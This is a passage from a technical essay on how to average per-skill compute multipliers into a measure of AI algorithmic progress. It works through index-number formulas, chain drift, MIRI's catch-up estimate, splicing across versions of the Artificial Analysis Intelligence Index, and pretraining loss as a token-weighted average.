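| Harmonic mean | 3.3 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Geometric mean | 4.5 | 5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic mean | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Changing the reference reverses the ranking of P and Q under both the harmonic and arithmetic means. Under the geometric mean, Q leads by 12% with either reference. *Determining merged relative scores*, a follow-up to the work of Aczél and Roberts, proves that if a continuous average ranks methods the same way after every such rescaling, the ranking must come from a product of powers of the multipliers. The powers needn't be equal, so a weighted geometric mean also qualifies.

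A laboratory with a fixed bundle of work can compare P and Q without a reference method by adding up the compute it would need with each. The harmonic ranking in the table reverses because equal shares of A's compute and equal shares of B's compute correspond to different bundles of work.

An average can pass the test of meaningfulness without being useful. Roberts describes an early index of air pollution that added the masses of the pollutants. Carbon monoxide made up more than half of all emissions on that index, but when researchers weighted each pollutant by its harmfulness, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%. Both results are meaningful because the masses have a common unit, but the first is a poor guide to health. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) treats usefulness for a particular decision as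 a separate requirement. An equal-weighted geometric mean of compute multipliers is meaningful, but that doesn't justify giving coding and recall equal weight.

### Twelve rates of progress

Real estimates can be much further apart than 2 and 10. One example is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post is about catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model has first reached it. It averages over levels of capability rather than skills, but the arithmetic is the same.

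The author took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold score, the author selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date to get a yearly multiplier. The last column gives the author's subjective weights for the thresholds.

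| Threshold | Models on the line | Period | Yearly multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 15.72 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70.02 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 10.92 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.60 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210.24 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 16.61 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 25.91 | 8 |
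| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16.50 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 29,984.61 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.11 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11.25 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.68 | 0 |

The post's headline range of 16 to 60 comes from the median and the weighted geometric mean. Other averages of the same twelve numbers run from 10 to more than 3,500.

| Average | Equal weights | Equal weights, without 45 | Author's weights | Author's weights, without 45 |
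|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | 10 | 9 | 20 | 17 |
| Median | 16 | 16 | – | – |
| Geometric | 30 | 16 | 57 | 25 |
| Arithmetic | 2,532 | 36 | 3,571 | 49 |

Threshold 45 accounts for almost 99% of the equal-weighted arithmetic mean. Dropping it more than halves the weighted geometric mean but barely changes the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the slowest threshold, 50, where the multiplier is 2.11. Without threshold 50, the equal-weighted harmonic mean would rise from 10 to 15. The 2.11 multiplier is based on two models released five weeks apart.

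The multiplier of nearly 30,000 is so high partly because it is annualised. The fitted line for threshold 45 covers less than seven months, during which compute falls roughly 300-fold, and a full year at that pace would give about 30,000. The multiplier also depends on the starting point, xAI's Grok 3, which was the first model to reach the threshold and used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with a much lower compute estimate, and the author acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

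The weights also have a large effect. The author gave less weight to the lowest thresholds because the data contain few weak early models, and more to thresholds with many models on the line. The top three thresholds got zero weight. In an alternative version that admits less certain compute estimates, the top thresholds have yearly multipliers of up to 2.65 × 10¹⁶. With equal weights, that version's harmonic mean is about 30, its geometric mean about 34,000 and its arithmetic mean about 2 × 10¹⁵. The author's weighted geometric mean is 55, close to the original 57, because the most extreme multipliers still have zero weight.

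Nematallah distinguishes repeated measurements of one quantity, where the best average depends on how the errors behave, from numbers that really differ, where the best average depends on what the user wants to know. In MIRI's table, thresholds 40, 45 and 50 have multipliers of 16.5, 29,985 and 2.1. The true rates are unlikely to vary this much between neighbouring levels of capability, so error probably accounts for much of the spread. That makes the median of 16 a safer summary than the weighted geometric mean of 57.

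### Objections to the estimate

One commenter on the post argued that the results were driven by two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had reputedly made up for weak algorithms with extra compute. In that case, catching up with those models would be different from catching up with more efficient ones, and a combined estimate would describe neither. The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted geometric mean fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still thought the mean had changed a lot for the removal of two data points and preferred the median.

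The same commenter considered the method unreliable because the rates for individual thresholds ranged from just above 1× to about 19,400× a year, even with only the most confident compute estimates. The author replied that the spread cast doubt on any particular number, but not on the direction of the finding. Most of the rates were still above 3× a year, the pretraining-only estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the author had previously relied on. The author's overall estimate was about 20× a year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2× to 200×.

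Other objections concern the scores. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. The author accepted both as important limitations. Another reader pointed out that some scores for older models are estimates of unclear origin. The author replied that using only models from July 2024 onwards gives similar results, with a median of about 17 and a weighted geometric mean of about 71.

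Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, caused more disagreement. The author regarded reasoning training as algorithmic progress like any other. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the total cost of a capability, but understates it for reasoning models because they do much of their computing when they answer questions. This objection seems right for anyone interested in total cost, and no choice of mean can resolve it, because it applies to the multipliers themselves.

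The author and the critic ended up with similar forecasts of the least training compute that a model would need by September 2026 to score 65 on the index. The author's central figure implied a 20-fold fall over the year, and the critic's implied a 13-fold fall. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and also expected the forecast to overstate algorithmic progress proper.

### Infinite multipliers and skills that get worse

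A multiplier is infinite if the old method's score levels off below the score that the new method reaches, because no amount of extra compute will close the gap. A new method can also make a skill worse, which gives a multiplier below 1. These two cases have very different effects on the three means.

| Coding | Recall | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6 |
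| 1,000 | 2 | 4.0 | 45 | 501 |
| Infinite | 2 | 4 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 5.25 |
| 10 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 5 |

A single infinite multiplier with any nonzero weight makes the arithmetic and geometric means infinite. The harmonic mean stays finite because it adds up the compute each skill still needs. If coding no longer needs any compute, the laboratory that used 50 units on each skill still needs 25 for recall, so its total falls at most fourfold, from 100 units to 25. Smith made the same point about computers, noting that if one of two programs that take equal time becomes infinitely fast, the total time only halves. Nematallah calculates that raising one of ten equal multipliers to infinity increases their harmonic mean by just 11%.

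A finite harmonic mean isn't always meaningful, though. The fourfold figure is correct if the old method could do the coding with 50 units of compute and the new method needs almost none. If the old method could never have done the coding, no finite amount of compute would let it complete the bundle, so coding can't account for half of the total. The harmonic mean is then finite only because someone set coding's weight to one half. In that case, reporting the new capability separately and averaging the multipliers of the remaining skills is more informative.

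When a skill gets worse, the harmonic mean falls most. Suppose the new method doubles the compute needed for recall, a multiplier of 0.5, while coding still has a multiplier of 10. The laboratory's compute use rises from 100 units to 105, with 5 for coding and 100 for recall, and the harmonic mean is 0.95, a slight overall loss. The arithmetic mean is 5.25, and it would still be 5 if the new method couldn't do recall at all.

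But a laboratory that trains separate models can keep using the old method for recall, and would then need 5 + 50 = 55 units, a 1.8-fold saving. *Accelerate Bench* in effect allows for this by assigning a speedup of 1 to any program that an agent has slowed down. A developer who has to train one general model with one method can't do this, so the multiplier of 0.5 is a real loss for that developer.

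## Fixed weights, chained weights and changing benchmark sets

The harmonic, geometric and arithmetic means each compare one old method with one new one. Published rates of progress usually span several years, so calculating them also requires deciding which year's weights to use and what to do when a benchmark enters or leaves the basket. Statistical offices face both problems when measuring prices, and their standard formulas also apply to compute.

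### Four formulas for compute requirements

Let c⁰ and c¹ be the compute that a unit of work in some skill requires with the old method and the new one. A unit of work could be one specialist model trained to a stated performance. Let q⁰ and q¹ be the amounts of that work a laboratory does before and after the change, and let Σ mean a sum over skills. Four formulas for the overall saving are:

- Laspeyres: Σ c⁰q⁰ ÷ Σ c¹q⁰
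- Paasche: Σ c⁰q¹ ÷ Σ c¹q¹
- Fisher: √(Laspeyres × Paasche)
- Törnqvist: m₁^v₁ × m₂^v₂, where each v is the average of a skill's shares of compute before and after

Economists normally put the new cost in the numerator, because they want to measure the rise in prices. These versions are the reciprocals, so a higher number means more progress.

The Laspeyres index uses the old bundle of work and equals the harmonic mean of the multipliers, weighted by the old shares of compute. The Paasche index uses the new bundle and equals the arithmetic mean, weighted by the new shares. The Törnqvist index is a geometric mean of the multipliers, weighted by the average of the old and new shares. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes.

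Three laboratories each spend half their compute on coding before the year-1 method arrives. The method has multipliers of 10 in coding and 2 in recall, and the laboratories respond to it differently.

| Coding's share of compute | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 17% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 50%, then 50% | 3.3 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50%, then 80% | 3.3 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

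The laboratory in the top row does the same work as before, and coding takes a smaller share only because it has become more efficient. The other two respond to that efficiency by doing 5 and 20 times as much coding relative to recall as they did before. The Laspeyres index is 3.3 for all three because it depends only on the work they used to do.

In *Exact and Superlative Index Numbers* (1976), Diewert gave economists a reason to prefer the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes. He called an index superlative if it is exactly right for a user whose preferences belong to a flexible family, one that can closely approximate any smooth homothetic preferences. Both indexes qualify, and the productivity index that Caves, Christensen and Diewert later justified is also of the Törnqvist kind. Superlative indexes nearly agree when costs and amounts change little, as is usual for consumer prices over a year.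 With the tenfold fall in cost in the bottom row, they differ by about 8%.

### Chaining two years together

A fixed-base index compares year 2 directly with the starting point, using one set of weights. A chained index multiplies the gain in year 1 by the gain in year 2, usually with new weights for each year. In the running example, coding gains 10× and then 2×, while recall gains 2× and then 10×. Both gain 20× over the two years, so every weighted mean of the two-year multipliers is 20, but a chained index can give a different result.

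| Rule applied each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic, equal weights | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Arithmetic, equal weights | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Geometric, 0.8 on the faster skill | 7.2 | 7.2 | 53 |
| Geometric, 0.8 on the slower skill | 2.8 | 2.8 | 7.6 |

Chain drift is the gap between a chained index and the direct comparison. If the skill that improves faster each year gets a weight of 0.8, the chained index rises 53-fold, even though no skill improves more than 20-fold.

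The harmonic chain understates the saving in year 2 for the laboratory that does the same work throughout. After year 1 the laboratory needs 5 + 25 = 30 of its original 100 units. In year 2 coding falls from 5 units to 2.5 and recall from 25 to 2.5, so the work now takes 5 units, a sixth of the 30. The full saving over the two years is 3.3 × 6 = 20. The harmonic chain goes back to equal weights at the start of year 2 and gives 3.3 for that year instead of 6, because it treats recall as half of the laboratory's compute when recall takes 25 of the 30 units. The arithmetic chain overstates the saving in year 1. It gives 6, whereas the laboratory's actual shares after the change, one sixth for coding and five sixths for recall, would give 3.3.

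For the geometric chain there is a simple formula. If the faster skill has weight w each year, the chained result is

20 × 5^(2w − 1)

The 5 is the ratio of the fast multiplier to the slow one. At w = 0.5 the second factor is 1, so there is no drift. At w = 0.8 it is 2.6, and at w = 0.2 it is 1 ÷ 2.6. Geometric chains therefore drift when the weights change with the gains, upward if the larger weight follows the faster skill and downward if it follows the slower one. The drift accumulates. If the two skills kept alternating for ten years, the chain with 0.8 on the faster skill would overstate total progress by a factor of about 125, and its yearly rate would be 7.2 instead of 4.5.

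Both patterns are plausible in AI. Researchers crowd into a skill that has started to improve, so weights based on the number of papers or leaderboard entries will tend to be higher for skills that are improving quickly. A benchmark designer who keeps replacing solved tests with unsolved ones puts the weight on whatever is still hard.

Price statisticians know chain drift mainly from supermarket sales. When detergent is half price for a week, shoppers stock up, then buy very little the next week at the normal price. A chained weekly index gives the price fall and the later rise different weights, so it may not return to its starting level even though every price has. Methods for training models are seldom forgotten, so this kind of reversal is rare in AI, and drift is more likely to come from different skills improving in turn.

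Chaining a superlative formula can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a laboratory starts with half its compute on each skill, then puts 80% into coding after the coding breakthrough and 80% into recall after the recall breakthrough. The yearly Törnqvist indexes are 5.7 and 4.5, which chain to 25. The Fisher chain gives 24, while the right answer is still 20.

### The circularity test

Irving Fisher, for whom the formula is named, discussed a requirement now called the circularity test. The index from year 0 to year 1, multiplied by the index from year 1 to year 2, must equal the index from year 0 to year 2. An index that passes this test has no chain drift.

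Very few do. Take an index F that depends only on the multipliers, a for coding and b for recall. Circularity requires that F of the combined multipliers be the product of the yearly values of F, which means that

F(a, b) = F(a, 1) × F(1, b)

Each factor on the right must be multiplicative, meaning that f(st) = f(s) × f(t). The only increasing functions with this property are powers, so F(a, b) = a^w × b^v. For the index to equal x when both skills improve by a factor of x, w and v must add up to 1. Fleming and Wallace used this argument for the geometric mean, but also required that the order of the skills not matter.

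Funke, Hacker and Voeller proved in a 1979 paper on Fisher's circular test that if an index passes the circularity test and a few other basic ones, it must be a geometric mean whose weights never change. The other tests require, among other things, that the index rise when any of its inputs rises and that it not depend on the units used to measure the goods. An index whose weights depend on how much of each kind of work people do must therefore fail at least one of these tests.

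A fixed bundle of work passes the circularity test, because its total compute at each date is a single number. That is why the laboratory that never changed its work got 3.3 × 6 = 20. But the bundle fails the test about units, because the amounts in it are part of the formula and have to be rewritten whenever the unit of a skill changes, so it isn't a counterexample. In practice, this failure matters little for a laboratory with a real, stable workload. Anyone else has to choose between fixed geometric weights and some drift.

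### Continuous chaining

Perhaps the trouble is that a year is too long a step. The French economist François Divisia proposed in the 1920s that an index should grow at each moment at the average growth rate of its components, weighted by their shares at that moment:

growth of index = Σ share × growth of multiplier

This is chaining with infinitely short links. The old and new weights then coincide, so there is no need to choose between them, but the result can still depend on the path between the first and last dates.

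Charles Hulten's *Divisia Index Numbers* (1973) gives the conditions under which the index depends only on where the skills start and finish. In the terms used here, a value function must underlie the shares, it must be homothetic, and the shares must be those of a user who divides compute to get the most value from it.

The laboratory with the fixed bundle meets this condition. Its share for coding starts at 50%, falls to 17% and recovers to 50%, and its Divisia index is 20 whatever order the breakthroughs arrive in. The rule that puts 0.8 on the faster skill fails the condition, because its index depends on the path even when the start and finish are the same. The index is 53 if the skills improve in turn, but 20 if both improve together by a factor of 4.5 a year, since the weights then make no difference. No value function could produce such weights, because they depend on which skill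 is improving faster and not on how much compute each skill requires.

Hulten's condition is hard to meet for benchmarks. Nobody buys benchmark points, so there are no spending shares from an optimising user. The number of coding tests in a basket depends on who designed it. As people find new uses for models, the value function also changes, which the condition rules out.

### Why anyone chains

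Given all this, fixed geometric weights look attractive, but a fixed basket goes out of date. If Hernandez and Brown had fixed one in 2012, it would still consist of image recognition at AlexNet's level, and it could not include writing software, because no system could do that then.

Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, lists six recent models that all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 95.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%, but it trails Fable by 7 points on a broader index elsewhere on the page. The problem is worse for a compute multiplier, because if the old and new methods both score 100%, their scores are equal over a wide range of compute and the multiplier could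 be almost anything.

The IMF's *Producer Price Index Manual* (2004) recommends chaining when neighbouring periods resemble each other more than distant ones do, because the Laspeyres and Paasche links are then close together and the choice between them matters less. It advises against chaining when prices and quantities fluctuate up and down. By that standard, the case for chaining in AI is good over long periods, since the models and uses of 2026 are much more like those of 2025 than those of 2012. The case is weaker from month to month, when one laboratory's release may improve coding and the next may improve something else.

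Splicing also helps. Statistical offices use it when they replace a basket. They price the old and new baskets for the same month, then rescale the new series to match the old one in that month. The published series continues without a jump, and changes in the series come from whichever basket was in use at the time. The weights are out of date for at most one period, and drift can enter at only a few links.

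The other is a multilateral method, which compares all the dates at once. The best known is GEKS, after the statisticians Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc. To compare two dates, it takes the comparison through every date in the set, including the two themselves, and averages the results geometrically. For the laboratory that follows fashion, the direct Törnqvist comparison over two years is 20 and the route through year 1 gives 25. GEKS counts the direct comparison twice and the detour once:

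(20 × 20 × 25.5)^(1/3) = 21.7

The method gives 5.25 for year 1 and 4.13 for year 2, which multiply to 21.7, so the circularity test holds for these three dates. It spreads the inconsistency over all the comparisons but doesn't remove it, since the result is 21.7 when both skills gained exactly a factor of 20.

It also changes the figures for years 1 and 2 when data for year 3 arrive. Statistical offices dislike revising published inflation figures, so those that use multilateral methods generally apply them to a rolling window of recent months and splice the newest result onto the published series. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, re-estimates the scores of past models when new benchmark results come in.

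### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, calculates its widely quoted Intelligence Index as a weighted arithmetic average of benchmark scores. The weights are fixed within each version, so scores are comparable and there is no drift. Every few months, the company releases a new version that replaces benchmarks and changes the weights.

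Version 1.0 dates from January 2024 and version 2.0 from February 2025. In August 2025, version 2.2 replaced version 2.1 after one day. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added tests of agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Since then the weights of the four categories have changed as follows.

| Version | Start | Agents | Coding | Science | General |
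|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Version 5.0 looks like a return to 4.0, but its categories have different contents, and the agents category is now called Knowledge Work. The components changed considerably even between the September version, for which Artificial Analysis published full weights, and version 5.0.1 of November 2026.

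| Component | What it tests | v4.3 | v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks from 44 occupations | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks at a command line | 10% | 10% |
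| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work at a command line | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 10% | 10% (hard subset of v2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 10% (Diamond version) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Avoiding false answers | 5% | 5% |

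The components that both baskets share carry exactly half the weight in version 5.0.1, leaving aside the new versions of CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam.

The changes had reasonable motives. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added tasks closer to real work, and doubled the weight on private test material to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable during a run of major launches, then decided that staying relevant mattered more. Updating an index's benchmarks usually keeps it current but makes its scores less comparable over time.

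The effect on scores is large. VentureBeat reported that the top models fell from 73 on the version before 4.0 to 50 or below on 4.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1, according to OpenAI's launch page, and 53 on version 4.3 a few days later. It scores 57 on version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. Plotted over time, Astra's scores would show a fall and a partial recovery even though the model hadn't changed.

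### Splicing the versions

Five models have published scores on both 4.1.1 and 4.3, which is enough to test whether splicing would repair the series. The last column gives the 4.1.1 score Astra would have if we linked the versions through each model. We calculate it by multiplying Astra's 4.3 score of 53 by the ratio of that model's 4.1.1 score to its 4.3 score.

| Linking model | v4.1.1 | v4.3 | Implied v4.1.1 score for Astra |
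|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | 68.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | 65.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | 65.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | 61.2 |

The three Claude models agree closely, and a statistician who had only those would probably trust the link, but it would overestimate Astra's score by more than 4 points. A link through Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, would overestimate it by more than 7 points. Rounding in the version 4.3 scores can't explain errors that large. Adding a constant instead of multiplying is no better, giving 65 to 67.

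The splice fails because the new basket gives more weight to things Astra is unusually good at. Its lead over Sol is 0.3 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on 4.2 and 6 on 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has enough detail to show where the 6 points come from. Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 51% against Sol's 92%, which adds about 2 points at a weight of 5%. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced an older edition in version 4.3, adds another 1.9, from a 19-point lead at a weight of 10%. Astra is behind Sol on GDPval-AA, which reduces its overall lead.

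Within the same month, Astra's lead over Sol ranged from almost nothing to 6 points, depending on the version of the index. Each figure is correct for its own basket. An index that chained the old version up to Sol and the new version from Sol to Astra would include all 6 points, even though OpenAI had barely advanced on the old basket.

Revising an index can change scores noticeably even when the list of benchmarks stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one test. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60. Both scored about 2 points higher on the revised version, 4.1.1, though other reruns may account for some of that. Sol's increase was larger than Astra's later lead over Sol on the same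 version.

### What a trend across versions would need

The cleanest solution is to score every model, old and new, on one version, which avoids the need for links. Artificial Analysis moves its published results to each new version, but this takes time and may never cover every model, since developers withdraw old ones. Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, found on 2 November that 15 of the 87 models he could match to the company's pages had a total score on version 5.0. He stores scores from the two versions separately and marks missing scores as missing, because a difference between scores on different versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models.

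One version can't cover a very long period either. A basket hard enough for the models of late 2026 would leave those of 2023 with scores near zero, too low to tell them apart, just as the old basket left the later models all near full marks. Some links between versions are therefore unavoidable. The five-model comparison suggests that the linking models should come from several developers, because models from one developer can give links that agree but are still wrong. Every linking model should also have unrounded scores on both versions. The spread between the links, here 65.6 to 68.7, should be reported with the result as a minimum estimate of the error.

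Measuring algorithmic progress also requires knowing each model's training compute, which the index doesn't include. Raschka points out that a difference in score can come from data, post-training, tools, reasoning settings or the compute a model uses to answer, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

With compute figures, there is no need to splice scores by deciding how many points on one version equal a point on another, because a multiplier requires only that two models score the same on the same test. One can estimate the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed score fell while version 3.0 was in use, do the same for version 4.0, and multiply the two factors. The result is still a chained index with a new basket in each link, so it can drift if each new basket favours the skills that are about to improve fastest. The method also requires enough models with known compute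 in each period, and several versions lasted only a few weeks.

### An index that chains every day

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) builds an index that chains daily. It uses results from Papers With Code, a public database of machine-learning results, with 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. For each combination, the day's improvement is the percentage by which a new result beats the previous best. Douglas and Verstyuk averaged each day's improvements and multiplied the resulting daily growth factors together.

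The simplest version, the equal-weighted index, averages only over the combinations that improved that day. Its activity-weighted counterpart gives each of these a weight equal to the number of results that researchers have submitted for it so far. Douglas and Verstyuk then defined "expanding" versions of both, which multiply the day's average by the fraction of all combinations that improved. Let n be the number that improved, N the number in the database so far, and a the number of submissions for each combination. Then

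equal-weighted expanding growth = (ΣZ ÷ n) × (n ÷ N) = ΣZ ÷ N

activity-weighted expanding growth = (ΣaZ ÷ Σa) × (n ÷ N)

where the sums run over the combinations that improved. In the equal-weighted case n cancels, which leaves the plain average over the whole basket, with a zero for everything that stood still. It is a chained arithmetic mean, like the one that gave 36 in the running example, but with daily steps so small that this source of drift nearly vanishes.

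"Renewing" versions replace N with the number of combinations that entered during the past year, so that abandoned benchmarks don't permanently lower the index. Douglas and Verstyuk preferred the activity-weighted renewing index and named its logarithm, set to 1 in 2009, the Aggregate State of the Art in ML Index. They report growth only for this version and give the expanding versions as formulas. Without the logarithm, the index doubles about every 2.5 to 3 years, while the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten.

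The choice of version makes a very large difference. Suppose the database contains 1,000 benchmarks, 200 of which are less than a year old, and 10 of the 1,000 improve by 5% each on every day of a year.

| Equal-weighted index | Daily growth | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% | 54 million-fold |
| Renewing | 0.25% | 2.5-fold |
| Expanding | 0.05% | 1.2-fold |

The average benchmark gets between three and four improvements during the year, for a total gain of about 20%, so the expanding index is about right. The basic index is absurd because it always puts all its weight on the benchmark that has just improved, which is the most extreme form of the rule that turned 20 into 53. The renewing index depends on how many benchmarks people have added recently. If only 100 of the 1,000 were new, it would grow about 6-fold on the same results.

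Abandoned benchmarks keep adding zeros to the expanding index, and these zeros carry no information about progress. The renewing version responds to this real problem, but dividing by the number of new benchmarks doesn't distinguish abandoned benchmarks from those still in use but hard to improve on. The doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years therefore depends partly on how fast people create benchmarks. Activity weights may shorten it further if researchers submit most results where progress is easiest.

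The index also does not isolate algorithmic progress. It counts an improvement the same whether it came from a better method or a larger training run, and it has no compute multiplier to separate the two. Douglas and Verstyuk related the index to the stock of computing hardware and the number of computer scientists, and concluded that falling hardware prices were the main driver.

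## Pretraining loss as an average weighted by token frequency

Pretraining loss is an average over tokens, and different tokens call on different skills. Whoever chooses the text therefore also chooses how much each skill counts, usually without meaning to. Loss still seems to avoid the trouble with changing benchmarks, because researchers have measured it on some of the same texts for decades, no model gets a perfect score, and nobody has to decide explicitly how much coding should count relative to recall.

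### The weights inside a loss

To measure loss, researchers run a model on text it hasn't trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of that probability, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If each token calls on exactly one skill, we can sort the tokens by skill and write

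L = Σ f_s × L_s

Here f_s is the share of evaluation tokens that require skill s, and L_s is the average loss on those tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a similar sum in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why loss falls smoothly as models grow. They found that most tokens in real text seem to depend on several skills, so assigning each token to one skill is a simplification.

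A compute multiplier based on loss is the extra compute, M, that the old method needs to reach the new method's total loss. Let b_s be the slope for skill s, meaning how far L_s falls when log compute rises by one unit. A new method with multiplier m_s lowers the loss on that skill by about b_s × log m_s. Giving the old method M times the compute lowers it by about b_s × log M. Setting the two total reductions equal gives

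log M ≈ (Σ f_s × b_s × log m_s) ÷ (Σ f_s × b_s)

So M is a weighted geometric mean of the separate multipliers, with each skill weighted by its share of tokens times its slope. Tokens that every model predicts almost perfectly, such as the second half of a common word, have a slope near zero, so they barely affect M however many there are.

Suppose a skill used on 1% of tokens gains 100×, everything else gains 2×, and all the slopes are equal. The multiplier computed from the loss is then 100^0.01 × 2^0.99, or about 2.1, so the hundredfold gain barely affects it. Even if the rare skill's slope were ten times as steep as the others, the multiplier would be only 2.9.

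In the running example, the share of coding tokens decides which year looks like the breakthrough. Again with equal slopes:

| Coding's share of tokens | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.8 | 20 |

The weights stay fixed, so there is no chain drift. Progress appears to speed up on text with little code and to slow down on text that is mostly code.

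The formula is a first-order approximation, which works when gains are small enough to leave the slopes roughly constant. We can check it in a case with an exact answer. Suppose the part of the loss that compute can remove is the same size for every skill and shrinks as C^(−α). Then

M = (Σ f_s × m_s^(−α))^(−1/α)

This is the harmonic mean when α is 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 0. When α is 0.1, the rare-skill example gives 2.07, close to the geometric mean of 2.08. The geometric mean is a poor approximation for enormous gains. If the rare skill's multiplier were infinite, the geometric mean would be infinite too, but the exact formula would give 2.2, because a skill with 1% of the removable loss can't lower the total by more than 1%.

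### Common skills first

The weights can also change as models grow, even on a fixed text. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a network learns each skill either completely or not at all, and learns the most-used skills first. They assume that the k-th most-used skill appears in a share of samples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), so after a network has learned n skills, the loss it can still remove is proportional to n^(−α). The total follows a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

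In this strict version, the slope is zero both for skills the model has already learned and for skills still far out of reach. All the weight therefore falls on skills at the edge of what the model can do, and it shifts to rarer skills as compute grows. The loss is then an index with a fixed basket of skills but changing weights.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and loss dropped sharply on each one but fell smoothly overall. The evidence from real language models is weaker. From the total loss of the Pythia family of models, the researchers inferred that the frequency of skills falls as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08, which would make the thousandth skill nearly 1,800 times rarer than the first. When they grouped tokens by the internal changes that would improve each prediction,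 the group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible, but the comparison is a weak test. On most tokens, loss improved at several scales instead of dropping once, and the researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that skills are discrete.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts fairly well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same idea to a limited supply of text, where repeating the same text adds no new examples of rare skills.

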